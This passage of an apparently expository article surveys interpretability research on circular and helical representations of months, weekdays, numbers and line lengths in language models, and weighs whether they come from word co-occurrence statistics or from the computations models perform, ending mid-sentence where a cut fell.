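# Do circular and helical features come from training data or from the tasks a model must perform?

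## Circular and helical features and the question of their origin

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Internally, it represents words and numbers as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that serve as the coordinates of points in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that the points for certain ordered concepts lie on curves. The months of the year lie on a circle in calendar order, as do the days of the week. The integers lie on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the number of characters in a line of text lies on a rippled curve. These shapes appeared in training without anyone designing them. One proposal traces them to regularities in the training text, and another to calculations that the models have to carry out on months, numbers and line lengths.

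### How a model turns text into vectors

A model first splits its input into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but the split differs between models. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, while GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, has one for each integer up to 361.

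Every token has an embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up before it uses any context. "May" gets the same embedding in "May was wet" and in "May I come in?".

Most current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers refines these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector already there:

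new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the residual stream at "is" starts as the embedding of that word, and by the last layer it has to favour "Wednesday". Attention must therefore have moved information about "Two" and "Monday" to that position.

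The model is trained to predict the next token. Given "The shop is closed on Sundays and", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens, without any labels marking December as the neighbour of January.

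### How researchers look inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, along one direction or in a small subspace. The month of the year is one example. As the month runs from January to December, its representation traces a curve, called a feature manifold.

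The activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have 3,584 dimensions, too many to plot directly, so researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In a table of people's heights and arm spans, the first component would roughly correspond to overall size and account for nearly all the variation. For the vectors representing the twelve months, a plot of two suitable components shows a ring.

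A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a number is even, from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. By the definition in *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), high accuracy means that the information is linearly accessible in the representation. The model may still not use it.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature. In a causal intervention, they overwrite part of an activation and observe the output. For example, with the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they could replace the values that encode "Monday" with those for "Friday" and leave the words of the prompt unchanged. If the answer changes from "Wednesday" to "Sunday", the model was using the part they replaced. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from the interpretability researchers Heimersheim and Nanda that such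 an experiment shows a causal contribution under one particular set-up and does not fully explain the algorithm.

### Circles for weekdays and months

The oldest results come from toy models. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained small networks only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (10 + 5 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock). They found that the networks that generalised well had arranged the numbers on circles. It was an open question whether a model trained on ordinary text would do anything similar until May 2024, when *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues) described circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

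They searched for features without starting from a list of months. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each activation into a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and then grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. Each group spans a small subspace, and some of these subspaces contained recognisable rings. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circular order. The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures something like intensity and sets the radius, so the whole figure is closer to a cone.

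Engels and colleagues also tested whether a ring was just two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other. They called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A circle meets neither condition, since knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so the test gives a score rather than a yes or no. The researchers had already picked out three rings in GPT-2 by eye, and these ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups.

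GPT-2 has the rings but cannot do calendar arithmetic, a result from the same work that bears directly on where circles come from. On questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, and 10 of 144 on the month version. Guessing among the valid answers would give about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right.

The weekday circle is seven separate points in calendar order, and the line joining them is added when the plot is drawn. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the Monday point slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined this in Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a clock time moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.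 In tens of thousands of snippets of web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

### A month as a Fourier feature

The month circle has a simple formula. Number the months from 1 to 12 and put month *m* at an angle of 30*m* degrees, with coordinates

$$(\cos 30m^\circ,\ \sin 30m^\circ).$$

January is at 30 degrees, February at 60, and December at 360, which is the same as 0. December is therefore 30 degrees from January, the same as February. On a straight line, December would be eleven steps from January. On a circle of radius 1, the distance between neighbouring months is about 0.52, and the largest distance, between months half a year apart, is 2.

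A sine and cosine pair like this is called a Fourier feature. Its period is the number of steps it takes to return to its starting point, here 12. A Fourier feature of period *T* puts the number *n* at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees, so numbers that differ by a multiple of *T* land on the same spot. With period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 37 are all at 252 degrees, so the angle encodes the last digit. With period 2, the numbers occupy only two opposite points on the circle, one for even numbers and one for odd.

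Addition on a circle is rotation. If the months are spaced 30 degrees apart, with January at 30, then August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months rotates it by 180 degrees to 420, which is the same angle as 60, or February. Rotation continues past December without a separate step, which is why many people associate a ring of months with modular addition.

### A helix for numbers

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, represent numbers both as quantities that increase without wrapping around and by their digits, which repeat in cycles.

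They ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360, took the residual stream after the first layer and computed its frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each period. The spectrum had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same periods in 2024. PCA brought out something different: over the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose in nearly a straight line with the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two findings in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

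$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^{\top}$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the angles are in radians, where 2π is a full turn. The matrix *C* assigns each of the nine terms a direction in the residual stream. With a single circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. With four circles sharing one straight axis, the shape is impossible to picture, and it is called a "generalised helix" only by extension. The number 37 has a height on the axis and an angle on each circle. It shares its angle on the period-10 circle with 7 and 17, and its angle on the period-5 circle with 2 and 7.

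The form of the fitted helix depends partly on the researchers' choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of slow oscillations in the spectrum, but included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The helix's straight component also breaks at 100, where GPT-J seems to switch to a different representation for three-digit numbers. Their interventions did show that the models use the fitted helix when adding, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have the same effect.

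### A rippled curve for line length

The third shape comes from keeping track of the length of a line of text. Much of the text in training data (emails, court rulings, source code) has lines of a fixed maximum width, and to predict where a line ends, a model needs some estimate of how many characters the line already holds. Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to build up the count itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, represents this count.

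They replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Although a linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, the model does not store the count on a line. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation among the points took six principal components, and in the first three the counts form a twisting curve that looks like a helix.

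Unlike the circle of months, this curve has two ends, since a count of 150 is not next to a count of 1. The ripples appear in the similarity between points. The point for a count of 60 is similar to those for 58 and 62, but as the distance between counts grows, the similarity falls below zero, then becomes positive again before fading. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. It appears when many values are fitted into a few dimensions while each is kept distinct from all but its near neighbours. A handful of Fourier features of different periods reproduces the curve almost as well as PCA does, so the ripple is related to the circle and the helix.

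### Two accounts of where the shapes come from

The statistical account holds that simple statistics of the training data determine the shape, whether or not any later layer uses it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of this account. How often two months appear near each other in text, compared with chance, depends on how far apart they are in the year and hardly at all on which months they are, so the figure for April and May is close to the figure for October and November. A system that compresses those frequencies into vectors will put the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia by a method that learns only from which words occur close together and never has to work out which month comes five months after November.

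On the task account, a model learns the curved shape because some computation that lowers the training loss uses it. For line-breaking, Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would be a poor way to store 150 character counts, because neighbouring values would be too close to tell apart unless the vectors grew very long, and because the model could not rotate one count against another to compute how much room is left. A theoretical version of the account concerns small networks that learn arithmetic. Modular addition gives the same result regardless of how the numbers are ordered or grouped, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network that has learned these rules must arrange its numbers in a closed helical shape.

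The task account could be right for some shapes and the statistical account for others, and people who study algorithms inside models need to know which applies to each shape. They often find a shape, ask what calculation it would suit, and propose that the model performs that calculation. If the task account is right about months, the circle is a clue to the algorithm, because a later step needs it. If the statistical account is right, the circle would appear even in a model that never calculates with months, and the idea that the model calculates by rotating around it is only a guess. That guess can be wrong even when the model answers correctly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which represents months on a circle, works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base ten and then converting 14 to February. *When Models Don't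 Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for a simpler task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents numbers on a curve, but it relies mostly on a single straight direction to decide which of two numbers is larger.

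## What "comes from the data" and "built for a task" mean

Whether a feature came from the data or was built for a task depends on what happened during training, so experiments on a finished model give only indirect evidence about its origin. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but doesn't use it to add months, which is the obvious calculation to use it for. That result alone doesn't show that the circle came from the training text.

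### Two counterfactuals

The accounts are easiest to compare by what they predict would happen if the same model were trained on the same text, but no later layer could read the ring of months. The statistical account predicts that the ring would still appear. The task account predicts that it would either not appear or come out different, perhaps with another period or flattened into a line, because the ring would be of no use to the altered model.

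Either claim has to be about a particular property of the shape, because different properties can have different origins. For example, the text might determine the order of the months around the ring, while some computation determines how round the ring is.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) contains a small case where the task account is plainly correct. A linear network, which can only multiply its inputs by weights and add up the results, receives two angles, each as a cosine and a sine, so each angle lies on a circle before any training. It must learn a version of logical AND whose answer depends only on the sines. During training, the weights on the two sines grow together, and the weights on the two cosines never change. The hidden layer learns a single quantity proportional to sin θ₁ + sin θ₂, so the circle becomes a line.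 Rotating the boundary between the two answers makes the network keep a different direction, so the learned geometry depends on the task even when the inputs stay the same.

The matching case for the statistical account is the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, because a word embedding model has no later layers that could use the embeddings. From these embeddings, and from similar shapes in large models, they conclude that the shapes "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". They also suggest that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern the geometry inside models in general, a much broader claim than one about how models represent months.

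### What researchers have said about origin

Feucht and colleagues favor the data explanation, writing in their summary of recent work that "these geometric structures are an artifact of data statistics". They leave open whether the structures do anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the field in much the same way. The two papers share most of their authors, so they count as roughly one opinion.

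Work on numbers has produced a more mixed answer. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies of periodic number features left open "where the structure comes from in the first place". Their own experiments concern remainders, such as a number's last digit, that a linear classifier can recover from the number's embedding. They conclude that "data, architecture, optimizer, and tokenizer all play key roles". A model can learn to encode these remainders from the way numbers occur among words and other numbers in ordinary text, or from addition problems in which each number takes up several tokens. If they are right, the data and task explanations each correctly describe one of these two routes.

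Plain statements that these features originate in the task are harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues open their study of line-breaking with animal senses, such as echolocation in bats, which reflect "what's useful for survival in a specific environment". *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the weekday circle as its main evidence that the placement of features is "likely very important for model computation". Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in their weekday and month tasks. The last two claims are about what a trained model does with a circle, but they can easily be read as explanations of why the circle is there.

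### Origin, use and upkeep

Arguments about these shapes often mix up three questions. The first is why training produced the shape. The second is whether the trained model's output depends on it. The third, which gets the least attention, is whether the shape would survive to the end of training if the model stopped using it halfway through.

What creates a shape may differ from what maintains it, because training continues long after the shape first appears. Many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at each step, so a structure lasts only if something counteracts the shrinkage. A ring could start as a by-product of word statistics and then persist, or become rounder, because a later layer depends on it. This could happen if, as Karkada and colleagues suggest, computations form on top of statistics learned earlier. They cite several studies in which language models learned simple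 correlations between words before more complicated ones.

A model's use of a feature therefore proves little about where the feature came from. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues found that the circles affect the answers to weekday and month questions. The same kind of circle exists in GPT-2, which cannot answer such questions, and in word embeddings, which have no mechanism for answering them. Mistral may have learned to use a circle that was already there. Karkada and colleagues also see no conflict between a feature coming from the data and a model using it. They write that the representations matter because models exploit their geometry.

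It is also a mistake to call a circle useless because one computation does not use it. Feucht and colleagues examined an addition step at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied only questions that add an offset to a starting point, and left out backward questions ("what month is 4 months before July?") and questions about the distance between two months. At layer 28 of the same model, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the average activations for each weekday. They then replaced the model's activation with points along that curve, moving in fifty steps from, say, Tuesday to Friday, and the model's answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday. When they moved in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The late layers evidently respond to position on the ring even though the addition step does not. This is weaker evidence of calculation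 on the ring than it looks, because layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, and the model's output probabilities also form a ring, since most of the probability that does not go to the right day goes to the days next to it.

Some structure in a model's activations may have no use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, another post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that happen to fall on a complicated curve in every training example. The model treats them as unrelated and never uses the curve. Anyone who plots its activations will still see the curve, or a distorted copy of it, and may well mistake it for something the model has computed. The example applies better to the middle of a network than to the embeddings, because its curve is already in the inputs, whereas a model has to learn where to put each month. Something in training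 must therefore have pushed the months into a ring, but this doesn't show that anything later in the model uses the ring.

### The objection that a task is also data

A serious objection to this contrast is that a language model has only one training task, next-token prediction. If it learns to add months, it does so because the training text contains sentences in which adding months helps to predict the next word. For example, "April" tends to follow "Five months after November is", and that is as much a fact about the text as how often "November" appears near "December". Every demand on the model is a property of the data, so "the data" and "the task" seem to refer to the same thing.

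The objection also applies to features said to come from the data, because a word embedding model has a training task too. It has to predict or reproduce which words appear together. Some theories of representation don't treat tasks separately at all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), for example, starts from the process that generates the data and derives what the activations should look like. Feucht and colleagues report an argument that a model which encodes its data optimally should arrange concepts in specific shapes. This argument is general enough for supporters of either account to accept.

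A narrower contrast still holds, between simple statistics and functions of several inputs. Simple statistics are counts of how often each word occurs and how often each pair of words occurs close together. Anyone can compute them without training a model. For the 25,000-word vocabulary that Karkada and colleagues used, the table of pairs has 625 million entries. A table of triples would have more than 15 trillion, and it still would not be enough for a question that depends on four words.

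Month arithmetic shows that the difference is real. Let *a* be the starting month, *b* the number of months to add (from 1 to 12) and *c* the answer, and suppose that a training set contains all 144 questions equally often. Then

$$P(c \mid a) = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad P(c \mid b) = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad P(c \mid a, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \equiv a + b \pmod{12} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

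April is the answer to one in twelve questions that start from November, and to one in twelve that start from any other month, so the starting month alone doesn't help predict the answer. Neither does the number to add. The two together determine the answer, so a model that gets these questions right must have combined them. If the model has also put the months on a circle, how often each starting month appears with each answer can't explain the circle, because those counts are all equal.

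In ordinary text, people write "two months after" far more often than "eleven months after", so sentences that do calendar arithmetic also raise the counts for nearby months in the table of pairs. Part of the regularity that Karkada and colleagues measure may therefore come from calculations that human writers did, which makes it harder to separate data from task in the case of months. The separation is much clearer for the character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied, since no pair of words in the text indicates that total.

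The two kinds of learning may also happen at different times. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how strongly each part of a model attends from one token to another, averaged over a large body of text. They then replaced the real attention with these averages. In three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the replacement made no difference to the loss early in training, but it began to matter around the time the models started to continue patterns from earlier in the same prompt. The averages describe the model's behaviour, not the text alone, and a version built from co-occurrence predicted the representations less well. They conclude that an account of the geometry "cannot be based solely on model-independent statistics such as co-occurrence".

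Karkada and colleagues describe a case that fits this conclusion. "May" is both a month and an auxiliary verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it refers to the month, the ring of months becomes rounder through successive layers. They say their theory does not cover this. Pair counts could produce the ring in the embeddings, but a model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which "May" is meant.

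### When neither account fixes the shape

Often the statistics and the task together still leave several shapes possible, and something else decides between them. This is easiest to see in a linear network with one hidden layer. If the hidden layer is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $y = W_2 h$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$y = W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x.$$

Suppose the hidden vectors for the months form a circle, and $A$ stretches it into a thin ellipse. The output weights can undo the stretch exactly, so the second network gives the same answers as the first on every input, and nothing about the data or the task favours the circle. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines the consequences for such networks. On a toy problem with a hierarchy of categories, one type of solution had similarities between hidden vectors that followed the hierarchy. Another type, which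 also solved the task, had similarities that mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

Real models have less freedom than this, because other pressures narrow the choice:

- **Limited dimensions and noise.** Many features have to share one activation, so a model may keep only the strongest part of a pattern. This can make a shape cleaner. Karkada and colleagues found that word embeddings for US states reflected geography more faithfully when the embeddings had fewer dimensions, since the weaker components carry more of the noise.
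- **Architecture.** When data consist of independent parts, *Transformers learn factored representations* reports that transformers put the parts in perpendicular subspaces. They first try the same arrangement on data that do not split up this way, losing accuracy, and add the missing dimensions later. Neither the statistics nor the prediction task calls for that detour.
- **Optimizer and random seed.** The optimizer is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums small enough for every number to be a single token, and the resulting shapes varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights.
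- **Tokenizer.** The same sum poses a different problem when the numbers are split into several tokens, since the model then has to produce each piece of the answer separately and handle the carries.

These factors are easy to mistake for evidence for either side. Two models trained on the same text may learn different shapes even if they perform the same tasks, and a shape they have in common may come only from a shared tokenizer.

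### Four tests

The counterfactual definitions suggest four experiments in which the accounts predict different results.

| Test | Statistical account | Task account |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the statistics and remove the computation | The shape appears | The shape is absent or different |
| Keep the computation and scramble the statistics | The shape disappears or loses its order | The shape appears |
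| Change the period that the task requires | The period stays the same as long as the simple statistics do | The period follows the task |
| Block the use of the shape during training | The shape forms and lasts | The shape never forms, or fades once the block begins |

The standard way to test the effect of the data without the computation is to train word embeddings. If the embeddings contain a ring, then co-occurrence is enough to produce one. This doesn't establish that a transformer's ring forms the same way, so a supporter of the task account can reasonably ask for evidence from the transformer itself.

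It is hard to scramble the statistics without removing too little or too much. If someone deletes every sentence in which two months appear together, words such as "ski" and "beach" still carry information about the time of year, so a surviving ring would not be evidence against the statistical account. A harsher method can remove the computation along with the statistics. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. That destroys the links between numbers and the words around them, but it also makes nonsense of nearly every sum and price comparison in the text. Training on arithmetic alone avoids the problem if the examples cover the possible inputs evenly.

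Researchers can change the period in arithmetic by writing the same numbers in different bases. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. If the models had learned the same periods in every base, that would have been evidence against the task account. A new base also changes the training data, and this is the objection about tasks and data. But if digits occur equally often, the counts of digit pairs are nearly flat in every base, so they can't explain why a model would learn one period in base 10 and another in base 15. The same experiment can't be done for months with natural text, because there is no large body of text written with a ten-month year.

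Blocking a model from using a shape is the test that best fits the definitions, but no published experiment appears to have done this for month or number circles. One difficulty is that the model can rebuild the ring in directions that the block does not cover. Another is that a model may use its embeddings in two places. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained, the same vectors represent tokens at the input and score candidate tokens at the output, so cutting off the layers in between would not affect the scoring. The most similar study, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), encouraged a geometry instead of blocking one. It reports that pushing the higher layers towards a particular geometry during training made generalisable reasoning 2.7 times as common. This is evidence that the geometry helps with reasoning, but the study concerned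 representations of abstract context, not circles. To test whether a ring persists because the model uses it, an experimenter would have to let the ring form normally, start the block partway through training, and see whether the ring decays.

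## How word co-occurrence alone produces circles

Karkada and colleagues derive the ring of months in their Wikipedia embeddings from word co-occurrence counts alone. They prove that the ring must appear when the text and the model meet certain conditions, and their proof predicts both the order of the months and the relative size of the ripples around the ring.

### From word counts to vectors

The argument starts from a table with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Write $P_i$ for the frequency of word *i*, and $P_{ij}$ for the frequency with which *i* and *j* appear close together. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The table records how far each pair departs from that:

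$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

A pair of words that appears together exactly as often as chance would predict gets 0. A pair that appears together twice as often as chance would predict gets 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. The score no longer approximates the logarithm well for extreme pairs. Words that never appear together get −2, although the logarithm would be minus infinity, and no pair gets more than 2. Karkada and colleagues counted two words as appearing together if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave adjacent words 16 times the weight of words 16 apart.

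The best-known embedding method, word2vec, passes over a text and nudges the vectors of words that appear together towards each other and the vectors of unrelated words apart. In a 2025 paper, Karkada and co-authors showed that this is roughly the same as looking for vectors whose inner products reproduce the table. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.) The inner product of the vectors for April and June should be close to the April–June entry, and likewise for every other pair.

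The best solution uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it: every number in the list changes by the same factor. That factor is the eigenvalue. If $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, ignoring signs, then coordinate μ of word *i* is

$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

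A 300-dimensional embedding keeps only the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues calculated their Wikipedia embeddings from this formula instead of running word2vec, so their results apply to word2vec only as far as the earlier approximation holds.

If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table and no eigenvalue is negative, the months' positions relative to each other depend only on the 12-by-12 block of entries for pairs of months. The other 24,988 words in the vocabulary don't affect them.

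### Four seasons

Suppose the block covered four words instead of twelve. Each season has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 to the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the block is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call a matrix like this circulant. This one has four eigenvectors:

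| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and multiplying it by the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The summer and autumn rows give −0.8 and 0, so the result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8.

The constant pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are a cosine and a sine with a period of four seasons. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.8, they put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the only input was a table of similarities. The remaining pattern puts winter and summer 0.22 above the plane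 of the circle and spring and autumn 0.22 below it.

The circle is round because symmetry makes those two eigenvalues equal. Suppose writers mention spring and autumn together more often than winter and summer, which raises the spring–autumn similarity to 0.6. The winter–summer pattern keeps its eigenvalue of 0.8, but the spring–autumn pattern drops to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Spring and autumn move in to 0.45 from the centre while winter and summer stay at 0.63, so the circle becomes an ellipse with the seasons still in order. The change also strengthens the up-and-down pattern. Once PCA has subtracted the average, that pattern's eigenvalue is also 0.4, so a two-dimensional plot might show it in place of the ellipse's short axis.

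### Twelve months

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart the months are, counting the short way round the year. This assumption, called translation symmetry, makes the block for the months circulant, so a single function *C* gives every entry: $M^\star_{ij} = C(i-j)$.

Any cosine that completes a whole number *k* of cycles in a year is an eigenvector of such a block. Multiplying the row for month *j* by that cosine gives

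$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+a)}{12} = \Big[\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12},$$

where *a* runs over the twelve possible intervals. The step from left to right uses the rule for the cosine of a sum, and the sine terms cancel because *C* is the same for three months forwards as for three months back. The bracket does not depend on *j*, so it is the eigenvalue. The matching sine has the same eigenvalue, and the pair places the months on a circle. Twelve months allow one constant pattern, five such pairs, and one pattern that alternates every month.

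With one cycle a year, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and form the familiar ring. With two cycles a year, they are 60 degrees apart, so January and July fall on the same point.

The sizes of these circles depend on *C*. In Wikipedia, the entries fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Let σ be the interval over which they fall by a factor of about 2.7, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. The circle with *n* cycles a year then has a radius proportional to

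$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}}, \qquad k_n = \pi n.$$

This formula is the limit for many evenly spaced words, and the one for exactly twelve is slightly longer. If σ corresponds to two months, the circle with two cycles is 0.62 times as large as the main ring, and the one with three cycles is 0.44 times as large. Slower waves are always larger, so the two leading principal components show the simple ring. If σ is tiny, so that each month is hardly associated with its neighbours, the radii are nearly equal and no ring stands out. A third component adds a wave that rises and falls twice around the ring, which bends it into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues attribute the ripples in other curves, including the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, to the same kind of faster wave.

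### Years and maps

Years do not wrap round, so the table has no large entries in its corners linking 1700 to 2020. If the entries fall off exponentially, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines (with the cosines shifted to average zero), and the formula for their size is unchanged, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If the entries fall by a factor of 2.7 over half the range, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next completes about 1.05. The slowest wave mostly rises with the date, while the next is high in the middle of the range and low towards both ends, or the reverse. Plotted against each other, the two waves form an open arch.

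A map has two dimensions, and real places do not lie on a regular grid, so no simple formula gives the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues calculated them numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that two states' co-occurrence depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map.

These waves may also explain why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date of an event, from a language model's activations, as Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, and a weighted sum of enough sines of different frequencies can come close to a straight line. For evenly spaced words, Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the probe's squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map, where *r* is the number of principal components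 the probe can use.

### What Wikipedia embeddings contain

Karkada and colleagues built their table from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2.72 billion words. The months formed a ring. When they treated a phrase such as "January 1" as one word, the 365 dates of the year traced the curves that the formula predicts. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open arch, with small kinks at the two world wars. The war years stand out from their neighbours because so many articles discuss the events of those years, and this breaks the symmetry. The leading components for the states resembled the ones calculated from distance alone.

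Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because embeddings calculated from a table with the symmetry must contain the waves. The empirical question is how closely ordinary text has the symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured this for the months in text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. They replaced each entry with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87 per cent of the variation in the original entries. With perfect symmetry, the two eigenvalues of the main ring would be equal. They were 2.17 and 1.59, so the ring is an ellipse about 17 per cent longer than it is wide, much rounder than the one in the broken season example. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart on this ring, against a prediction of 30, and 66 degrees apart on the next circle,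 against a prediction of 60.

For places, the evidence that coordinates come from co-occurrence falling off smoothly with distance is weaker than the maps suggest. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, predict place coordinates and years of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. Embeddings for Wikipedia entities, where each vector refers to one known person or place, predict coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B and year of death as well as Llama-2-7B. When language models do better, it is mostly at finding the right country or century, and much less at ordering within one. The paper suggests this is because the words associated with a place, such as its language and institutions, are largely the same across a country. A probe could then predict coordinates fairly well by recognising countries, even if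 co-occurrence did not fall off smoothly with distance. This supports the view that coordinates can come from word statistics, but not the claim that translation symmetry produces them.

### A network that only rebuilds lists of words

Since the Wikipedia vectors come from a formula, a sceptic may want to see a network learn the ring. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appeared in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. Word order was gone, and so was any sentence about adding months. If **f** is the input, the network's reconstruction is

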